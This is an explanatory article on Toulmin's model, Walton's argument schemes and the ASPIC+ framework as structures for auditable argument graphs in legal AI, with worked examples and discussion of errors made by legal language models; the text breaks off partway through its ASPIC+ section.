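# Toulmin's model and ASPIC+ as structures for auditable argument graphs in legal AI

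## What is an argument graph, and what does it mean to audit one?

An argument graph is a diagram or data structure that represents a dispute as a network. Its nodes are statements, or sometimes whole arguments, and its links show which nodes support or attack which others. Researchers in AI and law have worked with such graphs since the 1990s, because each party to a legal case brings its own reasons and a court has to decide whose reasons prevail. Argument graphs can also lay out the reasoning of language models, the text-producing AI systems that many lawyers now use for research and drafting.

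Most of an argument graph's structure comes from two bodies of work. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a six-part layout for a single argument. Half a century later, computer scientists developed ASPIC+, a formal framework that builds arguments from premises and rules and calculates which arguments survive attack. Auditing a graph means checking its parts, which a small case can illustrate.

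### The stolen bicycle

*Computational Models of Legal Argument*, a handbook chapter by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues on the history of the field, begins with a dispute over a bicycle. Someone stole it from Mary, and John bought it. One speaker argues that Mary owns it because she was the original owner, and the other argues that John owns it because he bought it. The first speaker replies that John did not buy it in good faith ("bona fide"), since he paid only €20. The other objects that John paid €25. The first speaker accepts the correction but keeps the argument, because €25 is still a reason to doubt John's good faith.

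Seven statements come up in this exchange, and each becomes a node. The links between them are as follows.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Mary was the original owner | supports | Mary is the owner |
| John is the buyer | supports | John is the owner |
| Mary is the owner | attacks, and vice versa | John is the owner |
| John paid €20 | supports | John did not buy in good faith |
| John paid €25 | supports | John did not buy in good faith |
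| John paid €25 | attacks | John paid €20 |
| John did not buy in good faith | attacks | the link from "John is the buyer" to "John is the owner" |

Mary's original ownership is a reason for a claim, so it supports that claim. The price of €25 is a reason against the statement that John paid €20, so it attacks that statement.

The objection in the last row is the only one that targets a link. John's bad faith only stops the purchase from counting as a reason for ownership. It doesn't challenge the undisputed fact that he is the buyer, and it doesn't show on its own that he isn't the owner, since Mary might have given him the bicycle afterwards. If a diagram allowed attacks only on statements, this objection would have to go in the wrong place, and a reader would then look for evidence on the wrong point.

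The links in the graph, taken together, favor Mary. The low price supports the claim of bad faith, bad faith disables the link from purchase to ownership, and no other reason supports John's claim. ASPIC+ turns this tracing of links into a calculation.

Prakken, in *Logical Models of Legal Argumentation*, describes a coarser style of graph that goes back to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, in which each node is a complete argument and every link is an attack. The bicycle quarrel then needs only a handful of nodes. The reader can quickly see which arguments attack which, but no longer has a separate node for "John paid €25" to inspect and challenge.

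### Why legal rules give way

If John had paid what the bicycle was worth, the attack on his purchase would have no basis, and there would be two conflicting claims to ownership, each supported by a reason. The rule that a buyer becomes the owner normally holds, but further information can defeat it. Rules and arguments of this kind are called defeasible.

Sartor, in *Argumentation in AI and law*, distinguishes deduction from defeasible reasoning by what happens when premises are added. Deduction is monotonic, so every conclusion that follows from a set of premises S₀ still follows when a further set S₁ is added to form S₀ ∪ S₁. Defeasible reasoning does not guarantee this. For example, a court may conclude that punishment is due because someone committed the elements of an offense, but it must withdraw that conclusion on learning that the person acted in self-defense.

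The withdrawal can be undone. In Sartor's running example, Lisa drives at 80 kph where the limit is 50, and a rule imposes a €100 fine. Necessity is an exception to that rule, so the fine does not apply if Lisa was preventing a greater harm. But if her only need was to reach a business meeting on time, the exception does not apply and the fine is reinstated.

Prakken and Sartor (2015) point out in *Law and Logic* that legislators can't foresee every situation a statute will have to cover. So statutes contain broad terms such as "duty of care" and broad exceptions such as "unreasonable", which someone has to interpret case by case, usually in a dispute between two parties who want opposite answers. Some exceptions appear in no statute. Prakken's example is the American inheritance case Riggs v. Palmer, in which a grandson killed his grandfather and then claimed his share of the estate. The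 court refused him on the unwritten principle that people may not profit from their own wrongdoing.

Deduction can handle exceptions if they are written into the rules, so that "an offer and an acceptance make a contract" becomes "an offer and an acceptance make a contract if the person receiving the offer was not insane". But every newly discovered exception then requires revising all the rules it affects. Worse, under strict deduction someone would have to prove sanity before any contract could bind. Prakken notes that courts instead apply the general rule until evidence of insanity turns up.

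Even with a perfect list of exceptions, a chain of deductions from facts through rules to a conclusion could not represent both sides of a dispute. If one strict rule makes the original owner the owner of the bicycle and another makes the buyer the owner, and only one of them can own it, the facts of the case produce a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so the deductions can't settle who owns the bicycle. The only way to avoid this is to delete one side's rule before the reasoning starts, which amounts to deciding the case in advance.

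*Argumentation in legal reasoning*, by Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor, gives a less artificial example of the same problem, adapted from an early program by Anne Gardner that sorted easy contract questions from hard ones. A seller offers a carload of salt, cash on delivery. The buyer sends back a form that accepts the offer but allows 30 days to pay. One rule makes "I accept" an acceptance, but another denies that it is one when the terms don't match. The paper defines an issue in logical terms as a proposition with no argument about it, or with arguments both for it and for its negation. A consistent set of deductive premises can never yield both arguments, so it cannot represent a disagreement like this one.

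Deduction is still useful in law. Sartor grants that purely rule-based systems have done well in taxation and social security, where a large body of rules is uncontroversial, and Prakken and Sartor report that such systems greatly reduced officials' errors in processing benefit applications. If nobody contests the rules or the facts, a single deductive chain may be all an auditor needs, so the case for graphs rests on disputes over one or the other.

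### Four questions for an auditor

"Auditable" can mean several things, and a graph may do well on one and badly on another. Four questions need separate answers:

1. Source: where did this statement come from?
2. Step: is the move from this reason to its target sound, so that the reason, if true, really does support or attack it?
3. Result: does the stated outcome follow from the graph as drawn?
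4. Faithfulness: does the graph reflect how the decision was actually made?

The claims in the bicycle graph are less well sourced than they look. John's side gave the €25 figure and Mary's side conceded it, which settles it between them, but nobody produced a receipt. The rule linking buying to owning needs a source too, because when the seller was not the owner, whether the rule holds depends on which country's law applies. The Max Planck encyclopedia entry *Acquisition of Ownership from a Non-Owner* contrasts a German model, in which the acquirer gains full ownership, with a French one that treats a good-faith possessor's possession as equivalent to ownership. English law in principle lets nobody acquire ownership from a non-owner, though it sometimes bars the old owner from asserting her rights. An auditor who finds "the buyer becomes the owner" in a graph with no legal source attached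 can't tell whether to accept it.

A language model may cite a source that does not exist, and an argument that relies on an invented precedent may have no other flaw. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material.

The step question is about the connection between statements. Sartor calls an inference valid when accepting its premises rationally justifies accepting its conclusion, and reserves "sound" for valid inferences whose premises are also acceptable. The audit question uses "sound" more loosely, for the connection alone; an auditor starts checking the premises with the source question. An auditor can check a connection only if all of it is stated. A police officer who tells Lisa that she owes €100 because she drove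 at 80 has left out the speed limit and the rule that sets the fine. Similarly, the bicycle graph's step from "John paid €25" to "John did not buy in good faith" relies on an unstated assumption about what bicycles cost and what a low price should make a buyer suspect, which John can contest once someone writes it down.

A step can also fail because nobody asked a relevant question. The error analysis of language models' legal reasoning in *LEGO* (2026) describes answers in which the model identifies the right general rule but never tests whether an exception defeats it. An argument graph of such an answer is missing an attack on a link.

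The result question is the most mechanical, because once the nodes, links and evaluation method are fixed, anyone can repeat the calculation. If a system displayed the bicycle graph and printed "John is the owner" underneath, the answer would be wrong relative to the graph, whatever the correct answer under the law of sale. Language models make this kind of mistake. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, records rare cases in which a model applied the law to the facts soundly but announced the wrong decision, or reached the right decision through a flawed application. In the *LEGO* analysis, errors of reasoning consistency made up just under 5 percent of the total, and its designers therefore wanted a final check that the chosen answer follows from the stated premises.

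Unlike the other properties, faithfulness cannot be established by studying the graph alone. Suppose a judge takes a bribe from Mary and then writes out the bicycle graph as the reasons for the decision. The graph misrepresents why Mary won, even though its sources are in order, its steps hold and its result follows.

The problem also arises, in a milder form, with honest judges. Legal theory distinguishes discovery, the process by which a decision-maker reaches a conclusion, from justification, the public case for it, which usually comes later and draws selectively on discovery. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, apply this distinction to machines. A system that reasons from an explicit base of rules can explain an outcome using the same inferences that produced it. For an opaque machine-learning system, someone has to construct a separate argument that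 mimics the system's inference.

The importance of knowing what actually drives a system's decisions depends on who is asking. Rotolo and Sartor insist that describing how a decision was reached is no substitute for justifying it, and a litigant who wants grounds for appeal may be content with a justification to attack. Someone responsible for the system's many future decisions has more reason to care about the process that produces them.

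### Why prose is hard to audit

A reader could ask the same four questions of an ordinary memo from a language model, but would have more work to do first. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a chat system that pairs each answer with an argument map, observes that readers of free text must identify the claims and work out how they relate before they can verify any of them.

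*From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an invented example from automated research. An AI agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from a baseline of 52.3. Both numbers are correct, but they come from different versions of the test data, so they don't support the claimed improvement. A reviewer with only the prose spends about 40 minutes of computing time rerunning the method, gets 58.1 again and misses the flaw. If the comparison is a separate claim with its evidence attached, the mismatch takes about three seconds to find. These timings are illustrative. A legal argument can fail in the same way, by drawing a bad inference from two accurate citations.

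There is evidence that the parts of a legal answer differ in quality. In *LegalScope*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 28 language models and model variants argue assigned sides of issues from real Chinese judgments. On a 100-point scale, the answers averaged 72.6 for whether the conclusion followed from the cited law and facts, but 66.9 for whether the cited law was relevant to the issue. The gap is modest, though practicing lawyers who scored a sample found one in the same direction. A single overall grade would hide this gap, which is a good reason to verify legal answers claim by claim, as *GANDR* (2026) recommends. A reader can't safely leave that checking to another model, because automatic scores in *LegalScope* had a correlation of 0.910 with human reviewers' scores on exam answers but only 0.312 on the case analyses.

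A graph saves auditors the work of finding the claims, but it doesn't make the claims true. Qian and Ge warn that extraction can strip a claim of its context or attach the wrong evidence to it. They also stress that the system under review often produces the structure that auditors will use to judge it, and that this structure can look auditable without being any more truthful. If a language model graphed the bicycle dispute and left out the question of good faith, the graph would look neat, and John's purchase would appear as an unchallenged reason for ownership. Every node and link might pass inspection, and an auditor would need to know some property law to notice the omission.

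## How does Toulmin's model take a legal argument apart?

An auditor is more likely to notice a gap in an argument when checking it against a standard list of parts. Toulmin proposed six parts in *The Uses of Argument*. Logicians since Aristotle had set arguments out three propositions at a time, as a minor premise, a major premise and a conclusion, but Toulmin doubted that three labels could cover everything people do when they argue.

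Toulmin took his alternative from the courts. In a legal case, lawyers have to distinguish between statements of claim, testimony about disputed events, interpretations of a statute, doubts about its validity and claims to exemption from it. Toulmin thought arguments in general needed equally fine distinctions, and he described logic as "generalised jurisprudence".

Toulmin objected that formal logic fits few real arguments. In *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, Verheij (2009) discusses one of Toulmin's examples: Anne has red hair because she is Jack's sister and all his sisters are redheads. The argument looks like a perfect deduction, but nobody needs it if all the sisters are in sight, because anyone can look at Anne. If they aren't, the general statement depends on earlier observations, and Anne may have dyed her hair since, so the conclusion holds only presumably.

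### Harry, born in Bermuda

In Toulmin's best-known example, a speaker asserts that Harry is a British subject. This assertion is the claim, the statement the speaker has to justify. When a challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?", the speaker replies with data, the facts that support the claim. Here the only fact is that Harry was born in Bermuda.

The challenger may accept this fact but ask, "How do you get there?" More facts wouldn't help, because the same question would arise about them. The speaker needs a warrant, a general rule that licenses the step from data to claim. Here the rule is that a man born in Bermuda normally counts as British. If the challenger doubts the rule too, the speaker supplies backing, the grounds for accepting the warrant. In Harry's case, the backing consists of statutes and other legal provisions, which Toulmin doesn't specify.

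The remaining two parts limit the claim. A qualifier, such as "presumably" or "necessarily", expresses how strongly the data support the claim, given the warrant. A rebuttal, introduced by "unless", states exceptions, in this case that both of Harry's parents were aliens or that he has become a naturalized American. In ASPIC+, by contrast, a rebutting attack is an argument for a conflicting conclusion. Toulmin's complete argument reads: Harry was born in Bermuda; so, presumably, he is a British subject, since men born there generally are, on account of certain statutes, unless one of the exceptions holds.

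Toulmin compares the difference between data and warrants to the courts' distinction between questions of fact and questions of law. He observes that people state their data but usually leave their warrants implicit. According to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), this is because the participants in a debate share the general knowledge that the warrant expresses. An outsider may not share it, and the data alone don't reveal which rule the speaker has in mind. *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, an entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, uses a different warrant for Harry's birth in Bermuda. Bermuda is hot and humid for much of the year, so Harry presumably knows how to behave in such a climate.

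Backing is a separate element in Toulmin's model because it varies from field to field. In an example that Verheij reproduces, Toulmin compares three warrants of similar form. The rule that a whale will be a mammal depends on a system of classification, the rule that a Bermudan will be a Briton on statutes, and the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim on statistics. Someone checking a legal warrant therefore knows to look for a statute or a precedent.

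Toulmin kept "Harry's parents were not aliens" out of the data because it only removes one possible exception, whereas Harry's birth in Bermuda creates the presumption that he is British. The distinction affects the burden of proof, because if the data had to include the absence of every exception, the speaker would have to establish all of it before making any claim. Strict deduction had the same difficulty with sanity and contracts.

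### A statute with an exception

*Evaluating arguments based on Toulmin's scheme* (Verheij, 2001) applies the layout to Dutch tort law. Someone has broken another person's window, and the question is whether this was an unlawful act. This version of the layout has no separate qualifier, but "presumably" fits because the rule has exceptions.

| Part | The broken window | What a reader can ask |
|---|---|---|
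| Claim | This person committed an unlawful act | Is this the point that the court has to decide? |
| Data | This person broke someone else's window, violating a property right | Did it happen, and what is the evidence? |
| Warrant | Violations of property rights are unlawful | Does this rule lead from these facts to this claim? |
| Backing | Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code | Is the article in force, and does it support the rule? |
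| Qualifier | Presumably | Is the conclusion strong enough for the standard of proof? |
| Rebuttal | Unless there is a ground of justification, such as obeying an official's command | Does the exception apply here, and are there others? |

An auditor can now ask about the sources of the data and the sources of the backing separately, and different people may be best placed to answer each question. A precedent invented by a language model would appear as backing, where a librarian could catch it without knowing anything about the window. To see what justifies the step from the data to the claim, the auditor looks at the warrant. If the rebuttal row is empty, a lawyer should ask whether the rule has no exceptions or nobody looked for them.

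### What programmers found missing

The data row in the table combines an observation, that someone broke a window, with a legal classification, that this violated a property right. The classification needs its own warrant. Chaining two arguments would make room for one, with the claim of the first argument serving as data for the second. However, Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that Toulmin's scheme has no notion of chaining, and therefore has no place for an argument that the data are false.

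Toulmin recognized that a challenger might dispute the facts. He wrote that a "preliminary argument" would then have to settle them, and set the complication aside. His model therefore leaves out much of what happens in court. In another of his examples, a prosecutor accuses Wilkinson of speeding, and two policemen are ready to testify that they timed him at 45 mph in a built-up area. If Wilkinson replies that they timed a different car, his reply fits none of the model's six parts.

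Rebuttals cause a subtler problem, because Toulmin was loose about what they oppose. He described them both as circumstances that set aside the authority of the warrant and as circumstances that defeat the conclusion. Verheij counts five different statements that an opponent of the Harry argument could attack:

- the datum, by saying that Harry was born in London;
- the claim, by saying that he has become a naturalized American;
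- the warrant, by saying that people born in Bermuda are normally French;
- the link between this datum and this claim, for which naturalization could again be the reason;
- the application of the warrant to Harry, by saying that both his parents were aliens.

The choice of target changes the result. If Harry's alien parents count against the claim itself, a program will report that he is not British. If they only stop the warrant from applying, the program should report that this argument gives no reason to think he is British, though he might still qualify in some other way. The target of John's bad faith in the bicycle dispute needed to be chosen just as carefully. The facts don't always settle the choice, and Verheij himself tries Harry's naturalization in three of the five positions. Programmers have also chosen different targets. *The Toulmin pattern*, a software encoding from Dstl,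 Britain's defence research laboratory, has the rebuttal contradict the claim, whereas other adaptations direct it at the rule.

Toulmin also gave no method for working out whether a claim holds despite its rebuttals. Verheij calls this a major omission and repairs it by calculating whether each statement is justified, defeated or neither. In the window case, the claim of unlawfulness is justified at first. It loses that status if the person shows that an official ordered the act, and regains it if the official had no authority to give the order. Regaining it requires chaining arguments, because the ground of justification is a rebuttal in one argument and the claim of another, which has its own rebuttal. ASPIC+ recasts Toulmin's parts as rules and attacks, and provides a more general calculation.

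### From a layout to a dialogue

Despite these gaps, Marshall, Lutomski and Storrs independently proposed Toulmin's layout as a way to present arguments in legal software in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Bench-Capon (1995) in *Argument in Artificial Intelligence and Law*. Expert systems of the period explained a conclusion by printing a trace of the proof, in which minor details could obscure the important points. Designers could use Toulmin's parts to sort that trace by role, and his warrants closely resembled the rules their programs already contained. Outside expert systems, Irish (1988), in *NCToulminCard*, documented a Toulmin card for Xerox's NoteCards software, and the dissertation *A Conceptual, Case-Relation Representation* used the model to analyze the principal argument of each case in a collection on contract law.

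Most people who used Toulmin's layout altered it. The usual changes, according to Bench-Capon and colleagues, are chaining arguments together, omitting the qualifier or the backing, directing the rebuttal at the warrant, and adding a presumption, which limits the kinds of things the warrant covers. Toulmin left such limits implicit in the wording of his warrants. For example, applying a warrant about "a man born in Bermuda" to Harry assumes that Harry is a man.

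Bench-Capon's 1998 dialogue game, described in *Specification and Implementation of Toulmin Dialogue Game*, makes several of these repairs. It allows chaining, drops the qualifier because the players agree on the burden of proof beforehand, and includes the presumption under the name "presupposition". One player proposes a claim, another opposes it, and a referee controls the turns. The opponent can ask "why" to get data, "so" to get a warrant, "on account of" to get backing and "presupposing" to get a presupposition, and the proponent must supply that part or withdraw. The program tracks which claims are still open and what each player has accepted, and the game ends when no claims remain.

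The sample dispute concerns a man's right to sickness benefit. The proponent says he shouldn't get it because he is lazy. The opponent grants that he is lazy but asks which law denies the benefit to lazy people. No law does, so the proponent argues instead that the man is fit for work. Before deciding whether that is true, the opponent asks why it would matter. The proponent supplies a warrant (people fit for work should not get the benefit), a presupposition (the work must be work that someone would pay for) and backing (a section of the Social Security Act).

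The opponent asks for evidence of fitness only at this point, and the proponent replies that he saw the man gardening. The opponent accepts this but raises the exception that gardening is not suitable work for the man. The players now swap roles, so the opponent has to defend the exception. He cites a ruling that "fit for work" means fit for suitable work and adds that the man is a university lecturer, and the proponent concedes.

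The swap of roles improves on Toulmin's original layout because an exception in the game needs data, a warrant and backing like any other claim. In the original, "unless" can introduce any exception, even one with no authority to support it. But the game drops the qualifier, so the record no longer indicates how strong each argument is.

The program let two people play by choosing from menus of permitted moves. Bench-Capon also worked out what a computer player would need. The author of the knowledge base would have to record each legal rule's source and sort the rule's conditions into those to offer as data, those to presuppose and those to hold back as possible rebuttals. Nothing intrinsic to a condition determines where it belongs, so the author has to decide. An auditor should examine those decisions, because moving a condition from data to rebuttal frees a party from having to establish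 it at the outset.

### Walton's schemes and their questions

In the 1990s, researchers in AI and law increasingly turned from Toulmin's single layout to the argument schemes of Douglas Walton, a theorist of informal argument. A scheme is a template for one common type of argument, with critical questions that test it. Toulmin had said that standards of good argument depend on the field, but left open what those standards were. Verheij explains that a catalog of schemes begins to specify them, and so avoids the conclusion that any argument is acceptable.

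Walton's scheme for expert opinion has three premises: someone, E, is an expert in a domain D; E has vouched for the truth of a statement, A; and A falls within that domain. The conclusion is that A is plausibly true. The scheme could supply a premise that the bicycle dispute lacked, about what the bicycle was worth. Suppose a dealer testifies that it would normally sell for €200. Then E is the dealer, D is the market in used bicycles, and A is the statement about the price. Walton's five critical questions become:

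1. Is the dealer a genuine expert on used bicycles, or does she sell only new ones?
2. Did she really say €200?
3. Is the price of this bicycle a matter within her field?
4. Do other dealers agree?
5. Does her figure fit the known evidence, such as a bent frame?

The first three questions test the premises, so they cover attacks on the data, which Toulmin's layout had no place for. The last two concern exceptions and work much like Toulmin's rebuttals. Verheij distinguishes two further types of critical question: whether experts are reliable on this sort of fact at all, and whether there are other reasons for or against the conclusion.

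Toulmin's layout can also accommodate expert opinion. ICAR reproduces an example from 1960 about Klaus Knorr, a Princeton professor who had written about Soviet nuclear calculations. The warrant is that Knorr is reliable on the subject, the backing is his post, his lack of bias and his record, and the rebuttal is that better-qualified authorities may disagree. These points are sensible, but the analyst had to think of each one. A scheme provides its questions in advance, so someone who knows little about expert evidence can still notice when nobody has asked whether other experts agree.

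Critical questions reveal only the omissions that someone anticipated when drawing up the scheme, and a legal dispute may depend on something else. None of the five questions covers whether the dealer is Mary's sister, for example. A later version of the scheme does include questions about whether the expert is personally reliable and whether the assertion is based on evidence.

Software soon incorporated the schemes. Araucaria, a diagramming program by Chris Reed and Glenn Rowe, lets a user label a step as an instance of a scheme and then shows the relevant questions. If the user labels an inference from smoke to fire as an argument from sign, for example, one question is what else might explain the smoke. But Araucaria's standard diagrams don't distinguish warrants from data. Many formal frameworks have also stopped requiring backing for their rules, as Bench-Capon and colleagues note.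 That is a loss for legal work, because auditors need to know where a rule comes from.

### The six parts and language models

Toulmin's own layout has come back into use with language models. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the tasks of legal language models by the parts of that layout. Data covers summarizing and classifying documents and identifying legal elements. Backing covers finding precedents and statutes, and the warrant covers reasoning from them. Claims and qualifiers cover predicting judgments.

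With this division, developers could test each task separately and trace a bad citation to the search that produced it. But the survey uses Toulmin's model to classify research, which can't show that building a system around the six parts makes it more accurate or easier to audit. Shao and colleagues report improvements, such as a 38 percent reduction in hallucinations for the Chinese system ChatLaw, but they link that figure to specialized sub-models and structured legal knowledge. Some tasks also fit their assigned parts loosely. For example, a predicted judgment forecasts what a court will do, whereas Toulmin's qualifier describes how well the stated data support the claim.

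Even specialists confuse the parts of Toulmin's model. Shao and colleagues write in one sentence that backing supports the data and in the next that it supports the warrant. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* defines backing correctly, then describes it as reinforcing the facts. In a legal argument graph, this mistake would present a statute as evidence that something happened. A language model that learned from such descriptions might well repeat the mistake.

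Outside law, *GroundWork* (2026) places the six parts between a user and a language model, so that the user can accept a piece of evidence while questioning the warrant. *Odyssey* (2026) describes TRACE, Kim and Yang's method, which labels each sentence of a model's reasoning with a Toulmin part or one of two extra labels, monitoring and evaluation, and then scores the reasoning. *Odyssey* also has its own Toulmin component, whose sample results include entries such as "5/5 roles". That count shows only that every role is filled, so an argument with a false warrant and an invented statute could also get 5/5.

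The closest thing to a test of whether the layout helps in legal work involved students and no language model. Silva, Moura and Terrematte (2015), in *ARG*, built a teaching tool in which users fill in Toulmin's parts, and tried it on 206 law students in Brazil in 2014. The students argued for or against upholding the convictions of fictional cave explorers who, while trapped, killed and ate a companion to survive. Silva and colleagues found the arguments students made after using the tool "remarkably more concise, precise" and harder to criticize than their earlier ones. They give no figures and mention no control group, so practice alone could explain the improvement, and they say more tests are needed. Their worked example for the case fills in the claim, data, warrant and backing but omits the rebuttal, although the dispute is about whether the law of murder allows an exception.

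## How does ASPIC+ decide which arguments survive?

ASPIC+ builds every argument that a set of premises and rules can produce, finds the attacks between these arguments, and uses preferences to discard some of the attacks. It then applies a rule for accepting arguments, which gives each one a verdict. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) sets out the framework in full.

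ASPIC+ uses the acceptance rules from Dung's 1995 theory, which takes a set of arguments and attacks as given and leaves open how to define them. In a handbook chapter, Modgil and Prakken present ASPIC+ as the result of a line of research on these definitions, which includes an earlier framework, ASPIC, from a European Union project.

### From premises and rules to arguments

A designer starts by choosing a logical language, L, which contains every statement the system can express, and specifying which statements conflict. Two statements are contradictories if each conflicts with the other, as "John paid €20" and "John paid €25" do. If only the first conflicts with the second, the first is a contrary of the second. For example, a contract program might assume that nobody can show the buyer was insane. Proof of insanity counts against that assumption, but the assumption doesn't count against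 the proof.

The designer then supplies two kinds of rule:

- A strict rule, φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, means that anyone who accepts φ₁ to φₙ must accept ψ, no matter what.
- A defeasible rule, φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ, means that anyone who accepts φ₁ to φₙ must accept ψ unless there is a good reason not to.

Each defeasible rule has a name, which is a statement in L meaning "this rule applies". These names let people argue about whether a rule applies, as well as use the rule in their arguments.

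Finally, the designer supplies a knowledge base, K, of axioms, which cannot be attacked, and ordinary premises, which can.

An argument is then anything that these steps can build:

1. Every statement in K is an argument, with itself as its conclusion.
2. If A₁, …, Aₙ are arguments with conclusions φ₁, …, φₙ, and there is a rule from φ₁, …, φₙ to ψ, then applying the rule to them gives a new argument with conclusion ψ.

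Repeating the second step chains arguments together, which Toulmin's layout did not provide for. The result is a tree with premises at the bottom and the final conclusion at the top. Every smaller argument inside the tree is a subargument.

For the bicycle dispute, "Mary was the original owner" and "John is the buyer" can be axioms, because neither side disputes them. The two prices are ordinary premises. Both go into the knowledge base even though they conflict, since each has someone asserting it. Five defeasible rules are enough:

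- r1: Mary was the original owner ⇒ Mary is the owner
- r2: John is the buyer ⇒ John is the owner
- r3: John paid €20 ⇒ John bought in bad faith
- r4: John paid €25 ⇒ John bought in bad faith
- r5: John bought in bad faith ⇒ r2 does not apply

The two ownership claims are contradictories, and so are the two prices. There are no strict rules.

### Three kinds of attack

An argument A can attack an argument B in three ways, and in each case A's conclusion has to conflict with something in B:

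- A undermines B if its conclusion conflicts with one of B's ordinary premises.
- A rebuts B if its conclusion conflicts with the conclusion of a defeasible rule used in B.
- A undercuts B if its conclusion is that a defeasible rule used in B does not apply.

The philosopher John Pollock's standard example of undercutting is an object that looks red. Its appearance is normally a reason to think it is red, but that reason fails if a red light is shining on it. The light is not evidence that the object is some other color. John's bad faith undercuts the argument from his purchase in the same way.

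All three attacks target fallible parts of an argument. Axioms, strict rules and the conclusions of strict rules cannot be attacked, though the ban on attacking those conclusions has caused a long dispute. An attack on a subargument also counts as an attack on every argument that contains it.

An argument can attack another only through its final conclusion. The argument that John bought in bad faith doesn't attack his claim to ownership until r5 extends it to the conclusion that r2 does not apply. Modgil and Prakken adopt this restriction partly because people argue this way and partly for a practical reason. If an argument could attack through its intermediate conclusions, every pointless extension of it would be another attacker, and with all of classical logic available there would be infinitely many.

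The bicycle theory produces ten arguments. Two are the axioms, which attack nothing. The other eight are as follows.

| Argument | How it is built | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| M | Original ownership, then r1: Mary is the owner | J, by rebutting |
| J | Purchase, then r2: John is the owner | M, by rebutting |
| P20 | Premise: John paid €20 | P25, B25 and U25, by undermining |
| P25 | Premise: John paid €25 | P20, B20 and U20, by undermining |
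| B20 | P20, then r3: John bought in bad faith | Nothing |
| B25 | P25, then r4: John bought in bad faith | Nothing |
| U20 | B20, then r5: r2 does not apply | J, by undercutting |
| U25 | B25, then r5: r2 does not apply | J, by undercutting |

### When an attack succeeds

Some attacks fail because the target is stronger. ASPIC+ therefore takes a preference ordering over arguments as input, in which A ≺ B means A is strictly weaker than B. If A rebuts or undermines B at some subargument B′, A defeats B unless A ≺ B′. If two arguments attack each other and neither is strictly weaker, they defeat each other.

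Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of preferences. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so it would be contradictory to let another preference block it. In their account, attacks from a one-way contrary also succeed regardless of preferences. Someone who thinks the undercutter is wrong has to argue against it, for example by denying that John acted in bad faith.

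Arguments have to be compared at the point where they conflict. Modgil and Prakken discuss an example in which an expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a three-year-old replies that it is not a Stradivarius. The expert is more reliable, so the child's attack fails. But if the expert's argument is a single node with the conclusion "expensive", it doesn't attack the child's argument either, and a program may accept both, even though they disagree about whether the violin is a Stradivarius. ASPIC+ avoids this by also treating the expert's claim that the violin is a Stradivarius as the conclusion of a separate argument, which defeats the child's.

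Designers usually have a ranking of rules and premises and need to derive a ranking of arguments from it, commonly by the last-link or weakest-link principle. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules in each argument, and looks at ordinary premises only if neither argument has any defeasible rules. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and all the ordinary premises, and both comparisons have to favor the same argument. If both arguments rest only on axioms, it compares only the rules, and if neither uses a defeasible rule, it compares only the premises.

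Suppose Mary's original ownership is no longer an axiom, and her only evidence for it is an old photograph of her with the bicycle. Her argument then uses two defeasible rules: a weak one that infers original ownership from the photograph, followed by r1. John's argument uses only one, r2. Suppose also that r1 outranks r2, and r2 outranks the photograph rule. The last-link principle compares r1 with r2, so Mary's argument is stronger. The weakest-link principle also considers the photograph rule, which is weaker than anything in John's argument, so John's argument is stronger under that principle.

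Even that result depends on how the program compares sets of rules. Under the "elitist" comparison, a set is weaker if at least one of its members is weaker than every member of the other set, which favors John. Under the "democratic" comparison, a set is weaker if each of its members is weaker than some member of the other set. John's only rule is weaker than r1, so Mary's argument is stronger again. Modgil and Prakken allow both comparisons.

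The usual view is that last-link suits conflicts between legal rules and weakest-link suits chains of factual inference, where doubt about an early step should carry through to the conclusion. Mary's argument involves both. An auditor who saw only that "Mary's argument is preferred" could not tell whether the law or a technical setting decided the outcome. The legal basis for these rankings, such as the priority of a later statute, is a separate question.

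### Grounded and preferred extensions

Once the defeats are fixed, Dung's theory takes over. It needs only the arguments and the defeats between them, and it defines several kinds of extension, or set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together. The definitions build on one another:

- A set is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another.
- A set defends an argument if, for every argument that defeats it, some member of the set defeats that defeater.
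- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A set is complete if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.
- A preferred extension is a complete set that no larger complete set contains.

Many versions of ASPIC+ define "conflict-free" by defeats instead of attacks. Modgil and Prakken think this is conceptually wrong, because two incompatible arguments remain incompatible even when one is too weak to defeat the other. They also prove that, under the conditions they set on a theory and its preferences, the two definitions produce the same extensions.

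Every argument graph has exactly one grounded extension. In a finite graph, an algorithm can find it by starting with the arguments that nothing defeats, then repeatedly adding every argument that the set defends until the set stops growing. A graph may have several preferred extensions, each a different way to resolve the conflicts between arguments. An argument is skeptically justified if it belongs to all of them and credulously justified if it belongs to at least one. A report that an argument is "acceptable under preferred semantics" could mean either, and if it means credulously justified, a conflicting argument may be acceptable too.

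### Who owns the bicycle?

Take the bicycle theory with no preferences, so that every attack is a defeat, and suppose the parties still disagree about the price.

The procedure for building the grounded extension starts with the arguments that nothing defeats. These are the two axioms, that Mary was the original owner and that John is the buyer. They defeat nothing, so they defend nothing, and the procedure stops. Mary's argument M stays out because J defeats it and no argument in the set defeats J. The grounded rule leaves ownership undecided.

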